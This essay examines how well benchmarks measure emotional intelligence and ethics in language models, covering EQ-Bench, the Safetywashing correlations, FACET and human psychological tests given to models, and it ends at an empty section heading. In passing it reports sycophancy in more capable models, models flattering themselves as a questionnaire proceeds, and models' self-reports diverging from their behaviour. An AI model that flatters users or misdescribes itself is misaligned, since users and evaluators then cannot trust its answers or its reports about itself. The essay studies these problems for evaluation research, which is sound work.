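Unlike EQ-Bench 3, which depends on a judge model's opinion, the first EQ-Bench had an answer key, so a warm or wordy reply could not raise a model's score. But its scores rose and fell with general ability, as scores on the older George Washington test had. Researchers have since found the same pattern in an ethics benchmark, and the reverse in tests of how models behave, where scores fell as general ability rose.

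### A dialogue, four emotions and an answer key

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) was designed to measure the understanding of emotions. Paech thought this was the best suited of Mayer and Salovey's four branches of emotional intelligence to models that only read and write text. In each of the 60 questions, the model reads a short scene of conflict or tension written by GPT-4 and rates, from 0 to 10, how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. In one scene, a critic named Brandon tells Cecilia that anyone who can't take criticism is in the wrong industry, and she answers that he dissects art like a corpse. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon now feels.

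The scoring has three steps:

1. Rescale the model's four ratings so that they add up to 10, as the ratings in the key do.
2. For each emotion, find the difference between the model's rating and the key, ignoring the sign.
3. Add up the four differences and subtract the total from 10.

Paech illustrates this with the following answer:

| Emotion | Model's rating | Rescaled | Key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
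| Offended | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dismissive | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **10** | **10** | **4** |

The differences add up to 4, so the answer earns 6 points. Paech subtracts the sum from 10 so that random answers average about zero. On the final scale, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the key. GPT-4 scored highest, at 62.5, and Ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 2.25.

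Because the ratings are rescaled, the score depends only on the relative strength of the emotions. A model that answers 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5 also earns 6 points, although it rates Brandon's emotions as only half as strong. Paech accepted this because there is no obvious way to decide how much anger a rating of 7 represents.

Paech also wrote the key himself. SECEU, a similar test that Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, used consensus scoring, which Paech thought had made it hard for a model to score much above the human average. He acknowledges that a key written by one person is limited by that person's insight. He also concedes that the questions have no objectively correct answers, and defends the key by pointing out that stronger models scored higher. But this shows only that capable models tend to agree with him, not that his answers, including those about Brandon, are right.

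### Two readings of the same correlations

EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on a wide range of subjects. They correlated at 0.94 with user ratings from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and at 0.91 with HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Paech counted these figures as a merit because he thought a good benchmark should agree with established general ones. He had predicted that emotional intelligence would closely follow broad intelligence in language models, whether or not it does in people, because most models have similar designs and learn from similarly broad text. He concluded that a test of emotional understanding could stand in for a test of broad intelligence, and 60 questions did give nearly the same results as 14,000.

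Someone who wants to measure emotional understanding in particular needs different evidence. The natural comparison is with SECEU, which also asks how strongly a person in a described situation would feel each of four emotions. Paech calls the agreement between EQ-Bench and SECEU weak. His appendix lists both scores for eight models, which correlate at 0.22. The appendix seems to have swapped the EQ-Bench scores of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Swapping them back raises the correlation to 0.29.

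| EQ-Bench compared with | Construct | Format | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECEU | Same | Similar | 0.22 | 8 |
| MMLU | Different | Different | 0.97 | 16 |
| Chatbot Arena | Different | Different | 0.94 | 11 |

This is close to the worst possible result by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because the tests that share a construct and a format agree far less than those that share neither. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same standard to mathematics benchmarks, which should predict one another better than they predict scores on history trivia.

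Paech blames SECEU for the disagreement, and he may well be right. SECEU placed Curie, an early OpenAI model, slightly above the average person and close to the much stronger GPT-3.5. It also required a model's four ratings to add up to 10, which penalizes models that are bad at arithmetic. In Paech's appendixes, SECEU's correlation with MMLU is only about 0.27, as we would expect of an unreliable test, but this figure again comes from eight models and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. If SECEU is unreliable, its disagreement with EQ-Bench doesn't count against EQ-Bench, but EQ-Bench still hasn't been shown to agree with a good test of the same construct.

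The correlation of 0.97 also calls for caution, because the 16 models differed greatly in ability. Their MMLU scores ranged from 27, barely above the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions, to 86. A range this wide can produce a high correlation between different abilities, just as shoe size predicts vocabulary in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen. Among the seven models that scored between 60 and 75 on MMLU, the correlation with EQ-Bench falls to about 0.56. Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 3.5 had almost the same MMLU score, but Llama scored 51.6 on EQ-Bench and OpenChat 37.1. EQ-Bench therefore measured some differences that MMLU did not. These may reflect emotional understanding, but Paech also noticed that his test was unusually sensitive to a model's size, and Llama was about ten times larger than OpenChat.

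### How closely a benchmark follows capability

A developer who trains a larger model and sees its ethics score go up could announce progress in ethics, although the model has only become better at tests in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after this kind of claim and proposed a way to check for it:

1. **Build a score matrix.** Each row is a model and each column is one of 12 general benchmarks, such as MMLU or a set of school mathematics problems. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
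2. **Find the first principal component.** This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. When benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, it works as a measure of general capability. Among 26 chat models it captured about 71 percent of the variation in scores. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, had a capability score of 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had −7.56.
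3. **Calculate a rank correlation.** They rank the models by capability and again by their scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always means safer, and correlate the two rankings.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. With *n* models and no ties, it is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on an ethics test, four models' ranks differ by one place, so *S* is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

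Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 80 percent means a correlation of 0.80, not that 80 percent of the variation is shared. For comparison, they note that the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. They treat correlations below 40 percent as low.

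They applied the method to three benchmarks they group under machine ethics. ETHICS describes everyday situations and tests whether a model recognizes the moral norms that apply, for instance by labeling an action "wrong" or "not wrong". MACHIAVELLI has a model choose a character's actions in text adventures and records how much power it seeks and how much harm it does. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer the user prefers.

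| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores tracked general capability about as closely as scores on one college entrance exam track scores on another. The amount of computation used to train a model would have predicted its ETHICS score almost as well. More capable models did worse on the other two benchmarks. The MACHIAVELLI figure is for the benchmark's utility score, and the figures for power (−46.1 percent) and violations (−53.0 percent) were similar.

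Ren and colleagues count the two negative results as low correlations. This suits their purpose, since nobody can present a larger model as less sycophantic if larger models are more sycophantic. For discriminant validity, however, a strong negative correlation is as much a sign of overlap as a strong positive one. Capability predicted a model's rank on the sycophancy test about as well as one capability benchmark typically predicts another.

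One reason may be that sycophancy takes some skill. A model has to work out which answer the user would like before giving it. A weak model that misses the hint will look honest, so a good score on a sycophancy test can reflect a lack of ability.

### Moral knowledge and behavioral tendencies

Ren and colleagues suggest that the split reflects a difference between knowledge and propensities. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is morally relevant. This requires knowledge and reading comprehension, so they expect scores to rise with general capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it knows, just as a person can know that swindling is wrong and still swindle.

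They warn that distinctions like theirs, between knowledge and tendencies, should not be trusted without measurement, and that a new test of tendencies could still turn out to measure capability. Their distinction also rests on only three benchmarks, one of knowledge and two of tendencies.

Their results for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, show why the caution is sensible. Some of its questions are ambiguous because the passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, one passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. For other questions, the passage supplies the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −37.3 percent and scores on the others at 76.8 percent, though both kinds appear to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. BBQ included the answerable questions as a comparison for the ambiguous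 ones, yet developers still reported scores on them as evidence of safety.

### Results from newer models

Most of the chat models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are now long out of date. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which they suspected that scores depended on following the answer format. They then applied an adapted version of Campbell and Fiske's checks to the remaining 48, testing whether benchmarks with the same label agree with one another more than with the rest.

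The two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, agreed more with tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge than with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also predicted which questions a model would get right, using either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one benchmark tested ethics and the other capability, using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark measured how often models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they also refuse harmless ones.

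So the 2024 finding about moral knowledge still holds, and it doesn't depend on the older models, because the study's main correlation results were similar for the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 from after it. The disagreement between the two ethics benchmarks is less informative, because a test of what a model knows about ethics need not agree with a test of what it prefers in a hard case. Desai and colleagues used only MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas, which have no clear right answer, because models had become too similar to compare on the easy ones.

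The evidence on sycophancy is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues included a sycophancy test in a group called "unsafe behavior", which correlated strongly and negatively with capability, as the 2024 results would suggest. But the group also contains a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which every correct answer counts as unsafe. More capable models are bound to look worse on that test, so the group's result can't confirm the earlier finding about sycophancy. The study covered only single-turn tasks and did not include MACHIAVELLI.

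It did not include any empathy benchmarks either. The best recent evidence on these is *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 AI systems held 20-turn conversations with a simulated user in need of company. Three judge models rated each system on ten capabilities, including recognizing emotions, validating them, and challenging the user when appropriate. The study doesn't compare the ratings with a general benchmark, but the order of the systems suggests a link with general capability. In English, GPT-5.5 came first, followed within its family by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which beat Claude Haiku 4.5. The GLM-5 models were an exception, as the oldest of the three did best. Overall, though, ranking these systems by age and size would give nearly the same order as the companionship ratings.

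Liu and colleagues argue that their benchmark measures something more specific than general capability. They cite the low scores of three models designed for role-play as evidence that immersive acting is different from being good company. But GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, two older general-purpose models, also finished near the bottom, so the role-play models may simply have been less capable.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how much the simulated user confided in each system. The greatest depth that a system reached correlated at only 0.25 with its overall rating. This is weak evidence that the two measures capture distinct qualities, because all 28 systems averaged between 0.96 and 1.43 on a depth scale from 0 to 2, and correlations shrink when scores are so similar. A related measure with a much wider spread, the share of a system's replies that earned the user's trust, correlated with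 the overall rating at 0.94. The researchers list a comparison of their scores with EQ-Bench and SECEU as future work.

### Is emotional intelligence in models fragmented?

If emotional skills simply rose with general capability, a model that was good at one of them should be good at the rest. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, conclude that this is not the case. They tested nine models in Chinese and English on a new benchmark called FACET, which has three parts:

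- **Perception:** naming the emotion that someone expresses or hides, from a list of 62.
- **Cognition:** predicting how someone will feel, choosing the best response to a social dilemma, and judging how severe a suicide risk is.
- **Interaction:** replying to a person with a problem.

Perception and cognition have answer keys. For interaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the models' replies in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings.

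In Chinese, GPT-5 got 63 percent on the questions with answer keys, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but came last of the nine models in interaction. Kimi K2 got 52 percent and came second in interaction. Lv and colleagues infer that recognizing emotions and responding to them are separate skills, and that emotional skills don't rise uniformly with general intelligence. FACET doesn't measure general intelligence, so it can't test the second claim directly.

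The published scores allow a check on the first. Averaging each model's results within each part and correlating the averages across the nine models gives the following:

| Comparison | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Answer-key average and interaction | −0.25 | −0.08 |

Models that do well on perception also do well on cognition, so these two parts are hardly fragmented. The only clear break is between them and interaction, which is scored by a judge model rather than an answer key. The low correlation could therefore reflect the change in scoring method as easily as a difference between skills.

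The scoring method may well be why these benchmarks rank models alike. Desai and colleagues examined what makes two benchmarks do this, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they separated benchmarks scored by a judge model from all the others, a shared type of scoring strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.53), but a shared concept did not (−0.06). To separate the effect of the skill from that of the scoring method, researchers could have models describe a hidden emotion in their own words for a judge to mark, and also choose the best reply to a distressed person from a list with an answer key. If recognizing emotions and responding to them are distinct skills, scores should then agree between tests of the same skill, not between tests that share a method.

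Another problem is that, with only nine models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.5.

Lv and colleagues also sort the models into types. They standardize the scores so that the nine models average zero on each measure, then subtract each model's answer-key score from its interaction score. Models with a positive difference in both languages are "interactive-dominant", and those with a negative difference in both are "cognitive-dominant". But the differences must also average zero, so unless every model does equally well on both measures, some differences will be positive and others negative. Splitting a spelling test in half would produce "first-half-dominant" and "second-half-dominant" spellers in the same way. Lv and colleagues cite the benchmark's ability to tell these types apart as evidence of its construct validity, which is circular because the types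 come from the benchmark's own scores.

A better argument for their view would be two skills that don't correlate even when measured by the same method. FACET offers a possible example: scores on the social dilemmas had almost no correlation with scores on perception (−0.12 in Chinese and 0.04 in English), although both use an answer key. But the nine models' dilemma scores were very close, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. On a test of only 60 questions, chance alone could spread equally good models by as much as six points, so there may have been no real differences in dilemma skill for perception to correlate with.

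The interaction ratings contain a more promising example. In English, GPT-5 came last for natural expression but second for helping people regulate their emotions, so the judge was not giving it low marks for everything. In Chinese, however, it came last for expression and second to last for regulation.

GPT-5's low overall rating in Chinese needs an explanation, because its two standardized scores differ by about three standard deviations. Lv and colleagues describe one. GPT-5 tends to acknowledge a person's feelings briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions, and the judge's instructions penalize stiff, heavily formatted replies. Such replies are a real fault in a companion, but they may reflect a stylistic habit that reveals little about what the model understands. Researchers could easily test this by telling GPT-5 to answer in a few plain sentences without lists and rerunning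 the comparisons. If its rating rose sharply, style would account for most of the gap.

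## Human psychological tests given to language models

EQ-Bench and FACET use questions written for language models. Researchers have also given models tests that psychologists built for people, including tests of ability emotional intelligence and the Defining Issues Test (DIT). These tests are attractive because psychologists have studied them for years and know how people score on them. But a test that works well on people may measure something else in a language model.

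### The same score by two routes

Suppose an empathy questionnaire has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten describe an empathetic person, such as "I notice when a friend is upset". The other ten describe the opposite, such as "Other people's troubles rarely bother me", so the scorer reverses their ratings by subtracting each from 6. A woman with moderate empathy rates every statement 3, and her average score is 3. A language model that tends to give high ratings rates every statement 5. Its ten reversed ratings become 1s, so its average is also 3, although only the woman's score depends on empathy.

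This questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations, so that researchers can compare their scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the idea with a simple model of how someone answers item *i*:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

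Here *X*ᵢ is the answer, ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's starting level and εᵢ is chance. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Under measurement invariance, a person and a model with the same ξ would be equally likely to give each answer. In the example, the loadings are zero for the model, because it would answer 5 at any level of empathy. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings match. It lets researchers compare how a trait relates to other variables in the two groups, but doesn't let them determine which group has more of the trait.

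Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire reflect traits or a preference for one end of the rating scale. They used answers from 56 language models and 20,993 people. For each trait, they compared average ratings of the ordinary items and the reversed ones, before reversing any scores. If the ratings depend on the trait, anyone who rates one set high should rate the other low. The two averages correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 among people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 among models. For example, models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues estimate that a preference for one end of the scale accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16 percent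 of the differences between people.

Most of the 56 models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed less of this bias, but there were too few to analyze separately. The result is a strong reason not to rank models by an empathy questionnaire, especially one without reversed items, on which the model in the example would have scored a perfect 5.

Tests with an answer key are less distorted by a fixed preference for one answer, because that preference earns few points. But one test-taker may still reach the right answer by working out how a character feels, while another remembers the question or notices that only one option sounds plausible.

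### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (*Communications Psychology*, 2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five tests with answer keys to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The tests included the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, whose key comes from a theory of emotion, and the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which Schlegel and Mortillaro had built.

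The researchers quote a sample item in a post about the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause: forgetting the office keys, hearing laughter, seeing a barking dog behind a fence, or hearing footsteps in a dark alley. The answer scored as correct is the footsteps. In another item, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting credit for it. The best answer is to talk to his superior, and the other options are to argue, silently resent the colleague or steal an idea back.

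The models averaged 81 percent correct (82 according to AlphaGalileo), and people averaged 56 percent. This is good evidence that, in short written scenarios, these models choose the answer the tests' makers considered correct more often than most people do. Since at least one of the answer keys came from a theory, the models can't have scored this well simply by always giving the most popular answer.

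The result is weaker evidence of the capacity behind the answers. Stories and news reports so often connect dark alleys with fear that a model could choose the footsteps as its answer without considering Alex's situation. People may take the same shortcut, but psychologists have separate evidence that people who do well on such tests also differ from others in ways that emotional intelligence should predict. The averages provide no such evidence for models, so they don't show that the models are more emotionally intelligent than the average person.

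In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. Across five studies, 467 people each took one original test, ChatGPT's version of it, a vocabulary test and another test of emotional intelligence. They found the new items as clear and realistic as the originals, and the two versions were similar in difficulty, reliability and validity.

Schlegel and colleagues think that being able both to solve and to write such tests reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding". This view has some merit, because a good item needs wrong answers that tempt people who understand emotions poorly. But the reliability and validity figures come from human test-takers. They show that ChatGPT-4 can write items that work for people, without showing that a high score means the same thing for ChatGPT-4 as it does for a person. If an original test depended too much on vocabulary,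 a close imitation would have the same flaw.

The researchers conclude that cognitive empathy is well within the models' capabilities, though affective empathy may not be. They also suggest that models have an advantage over people because they can perform at their best in every interaction, while people often don't use the skill they have. Their tests could not show this advantage because each scenario was tidy and self-contained. They acknowledge that real conversations are messier and that tests developed in Australia and Switzerland may not suit other cultures.

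### Moral stages

Early studies of moral reasoning in models relied on the DIT. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on five of the six original dilemmas and four new ones. It left out the other original dilemma, about giving a dying patient an overdose, because most of the models would not respond to it. Ranking the considerations at random would give a P score of about 31. GPT-3 scored 30, often choosing the first, third, fifth and seventh considerations regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 56, within the range of 53 to 63 reported for graduate students, and the other models scored about as well as college students or average adults.

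These labels were fragile. PaLM-2 did not respond to a dilemma about an escaped prisoner, so Tanmay and colleagues recalculated the scores without it. This raised the score of an early version of ChatGPT to 56 and moved its label from college to graduate school. The human norms also came from the original test, whereas the models answered a mixture of old and new dilemmas.

*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored 45.83 on a short version of the DIT, compared with a median of 50 among undergraduates. The paper takes this as a sign that the model reaches decisions by a process similar to human reasoning. But a similar score is weak evidence of a similar process, as the empathy questionnaire illustrates.

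Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the dilemmas from the Defining Issues Test (DIT) into other languages and had native speakers check them. Models scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, and ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than random ranking would. ChatGPT's low score more likely reflects weaker Hindi than weaker moral development. Psychologists had raised the same objection about people, whose DIT scores partly reflect how well they read.

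By 2026 the scores had risen so far that low ones were no longer the problem. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked 13 models to resolve six dilemmas in their own words. These included Heinz's dilemma and the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Some prompts simply asked the question, some told the model to reason step by step, and others told it to answer as a moral philosopher. A judge model then assigned each explanation to one of Kohlberg's stages:

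| Stage | Models' explanations | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The judge put 86 percent of the explanations in the two postconventional stages. Larger models tended to score somewhat higher, but the difference was small, and even the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference, with averages of 5.20 for the plain question and 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt.

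The human percentages are rough. The paper cites the Moral Machine experiment as a source for its baseline, but participants in that experiment chose whom a driverless car should spare, and the experiment did not sort their reasons into stages. Still, Kohlberg also found few people at the top two stages, so the contrast is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that models learn in training to talk about rights, dignity and universal principles, because human raters reward such language, but do not learn to reason morally. Their finding that models got higher stage scores when their explanations were denser in meaning (correlation of 0.61) and more grammatically complex (0.55) supports this suspicion, since the judge may have been rewarding sophisticated prose.

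Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kasat and colleagues expect a system that reasons morally to vary across dilemmas and to show a spread of stages similar to people's. But 13 moral philosophers would probably also give postconventional answers to every dilemma, and nobody would conclude that they could not reason morally. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to say. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which they describe as having less of this training and lower stage scores. But its average of 5.33 was higher than the averages of six of the other 12 models.

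They also compared the models' explanations with their choices. The two mostly matched, but some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave postconventional explanations for choices that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers treat this mismatch as a logical inconsistency, but it isn't necessarily one, because people can defend either choice at any stage, as Kohlberg recognized. For example, a model can give a principled argument against stealing the drug. It would be inconsistent, however, to argue that life matters more than property and then conclude that Heinz should let his wife die to protect the druggist's profits.

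### Why uniformly high scores tell us little

The high stage scores make it hard to tell the models apart, whatever the reason for them. Seven of the 13 models had averages between 5.17 and 5.33. Each model had 18 scores in the main analysis, so the lowest of these seven would have matched the highest if the judge had placed three of its explanations one stage higher. The scale also cannot register further improvement in a model that is already at the top, such as Qwen3-235B, which averaged 6.00.

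Reliability falls when scores bunch together because the real differences between test-takers shrink and the chance errors do not. Suppose real differences contribute 80 units of variance in a varied group and chance contributes 20, so the reliability is 80/100, or 0.80. If the test-takers are nearly alike and real differences contribute only 5 units, the reliability drops to 5/25, or 0.20. The scores will then correlate at no more than about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) even with a perfect measure of the same construct. A researcher who finds a low correlation between such a test and general capability could easily mistake the effect of low reliability for discriminant validity.

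### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from text that may include the tests themselves. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models for knowledge of four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When they removed the key word from an item, GPT-5 supplied it 79 percent of the time, and the average model 39 percent. When they asked for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

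Most models could match each item to the trait it measures, but this doesn't require memory of the test. Someone who has never seen it could guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about extraversion. When models were given only the questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked to reproduce the item, the average model came no closer to the original wording than a short definition of the trait would. GPT-5 came much closer, so there is stronger evidence of memorization for GPT-5 than for most of the other models.

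A model that recognizes a questionnaire's purpose can also answer in ways that make it look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models described themselves more favorably as they answered more items. Their scores moved by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and the effect was larger in more capable models. People also flatter themselves on questionnaires. Memorization is more damaging to a test with an answer key, because a model that remembers the key can get full marks without understanding the questions.

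New items are the obvious remedy for memorization, and Tanmay and colleagues wrote their four dilemmas partly for this reason. GPT-4 did worse than most other models on one of them, about a teacher who wants to rent a home in a vegetarian neighborhood. But most models did well on another new dilemma, and all of them did badly on two of the originals, so memorization can't explain the whole pattern. The items that ChatGPT-4 wrote for Schlegel and colleagues could have served the same purpose if other models had taken them before they became public. Once researchers publish new items, they soon lose this advantage because later models can train on them.

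### Wording and the order of answers

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then changed details that should not affect the answers. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 people did. They were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B then gave the same answer as before on only 19 percent of the sexism items.

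Larger and newer models have a similar problem with moral questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families about 20 dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 90 percent of the time, but no to "Do you oppose?" only 30 percent of the time. Huang separates its opinion from its habit as follows:

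- **Stance:** 0.90 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.20, slight approval on a scale from −1 to 1.
- **Pull toward "yes":** 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, a strong bias.

Someone who asked only the first question would think the model strongly approved. In Huang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.91, so it tended to answer "no" to both questions. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull toward either word, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their order, it favored the option that affirmed the statement, with a pull of 0.42.

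Huang's results also suggest that language models' moral opinions can be measured. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and another model recorded them, the results correlated with ratings on numerical scales at 0.87 for the median configuration. The models therefore had fairly stable opinions on these dilemmas, which a single yes-or-no question could easily have missed.

Changing the story can affect a model's moral verdict more than changing the format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models. In 37.9 percent of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but reversed when the point of view changed. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because a new narrator can suggest something new about the people involved. But the underlying conflict was the same, so a benchmark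 that tells each story from one side may mostly measure sympathy for the narrator.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of scenarios also shift human moral judgments, and that researchers have not settled whether models are more sensitive overall than people. Averaging over several wordings and orders, as Tanmay and colleagues did with 48 versions of each dilemma, reduces the problem for both, but it does not remove a bias present in every version.

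### Factors that fail to reappear

Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, the same groups should appear in both. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models on a questionnaire covering six personality traits. The expected six-factor model fit the human answers only moderately well, but a looser analysis found groups that mostly made sense. For GPT-3.5, the six-factor model produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it produced no solution. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, so the analysis could not be run.

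The standard check on a questionnaire, which measures how consistent the answers are, can miss this kind of failure because a model that agrees with everything is also consistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a study by Dorner and colleagues in which models' answers looked reliable on this check, although the expected factors fit them very badly.

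However, it isn't clear that Peereboom and colleagues should have expected the human factors to appear. Those factors describe differences between people. If one person took the questionnaire 400 times, the answers would vary with mood and attention, and there would be little reason to expect that variation to follow the six traits. The same may be true of repeated answers from one model.

Jung and colleagues instead treated each model as an individual, looked for three correlations that human studies had led them to expect, and found all three. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (0.47), those that valued authority more scored higher on "benevolent" sexism (0.43), and those that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). This is mildly encouraging, particularly the negative correlation, which a tendency to agree with everything would not easily produce.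 But with only 17 models, each figure is also compatible with no correlation.

### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues think these problems have a common cause. Psychologists choose a test's items and interpret its scores using data from a particular population, to which language models do not belong. A model that takes the test will still get a score, but that score does not justify the same conclusions as it would for a member of that population.

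Sühr and colleagues also object that studies comparing models with people are rarely designed to show whether a questionnaire fails to measure personality in models. Researchers can call a model's personality humanlike if its average scores resemble people's, and different if they don't. Sühr and colleagues would rather have researchers identify how models differ from one another and build tests for those differences. They concede that this is hard, because nobody has established what would count as a representative sample of models, or whether a model is more like one person or a whole population.

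The best defense of giving human tests to language models is that the tests can still serve as tasks with known content. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, for example, asks what causes which emotion. A model that answers most of its questions correctly can answer questions of that kind, which is useful to know when building a chatbot that gives advice. This claim does not require measurement invariance, because it is not about a trait that models and people share. When the test is used this way, the human average only indicates how hard the questions are for people.

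Sühr and colleagues accept this modest use and say that such comparisons "can offer valuable insights into LLM capabilities". But they warn that a model that outperforms people on one task may not do so on another. So a model that beats most people at choosing the cause of Alex's fear may do worse than those people at noticing fear in a long conversation where nobody mentions it.

New tests designed for language models would still need human evidence. Sühr and colleagues accept that if researchers use a word with a clear human meaning, such as "intelligence", the scores must fit what psychologists know about the human trait. The same applies to "empathy". Tests designed for models can also fail in familiar ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that what the models reported about themselves did not match their behavior.

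Human tests have an advantage over new ones because psychologists already know how hard people find each item. Suppose a group of people and a group of models both average 80 percent on a test of emotional understanding. If they reach their answers in the same way, they should mostly miss the same items. If the models instead miss questions that nearly all people get right and correctly answer those that most people miss, the two groups are reaching their answers differently, despite their equal averages.

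## Benchmarks that try to measure moral competence

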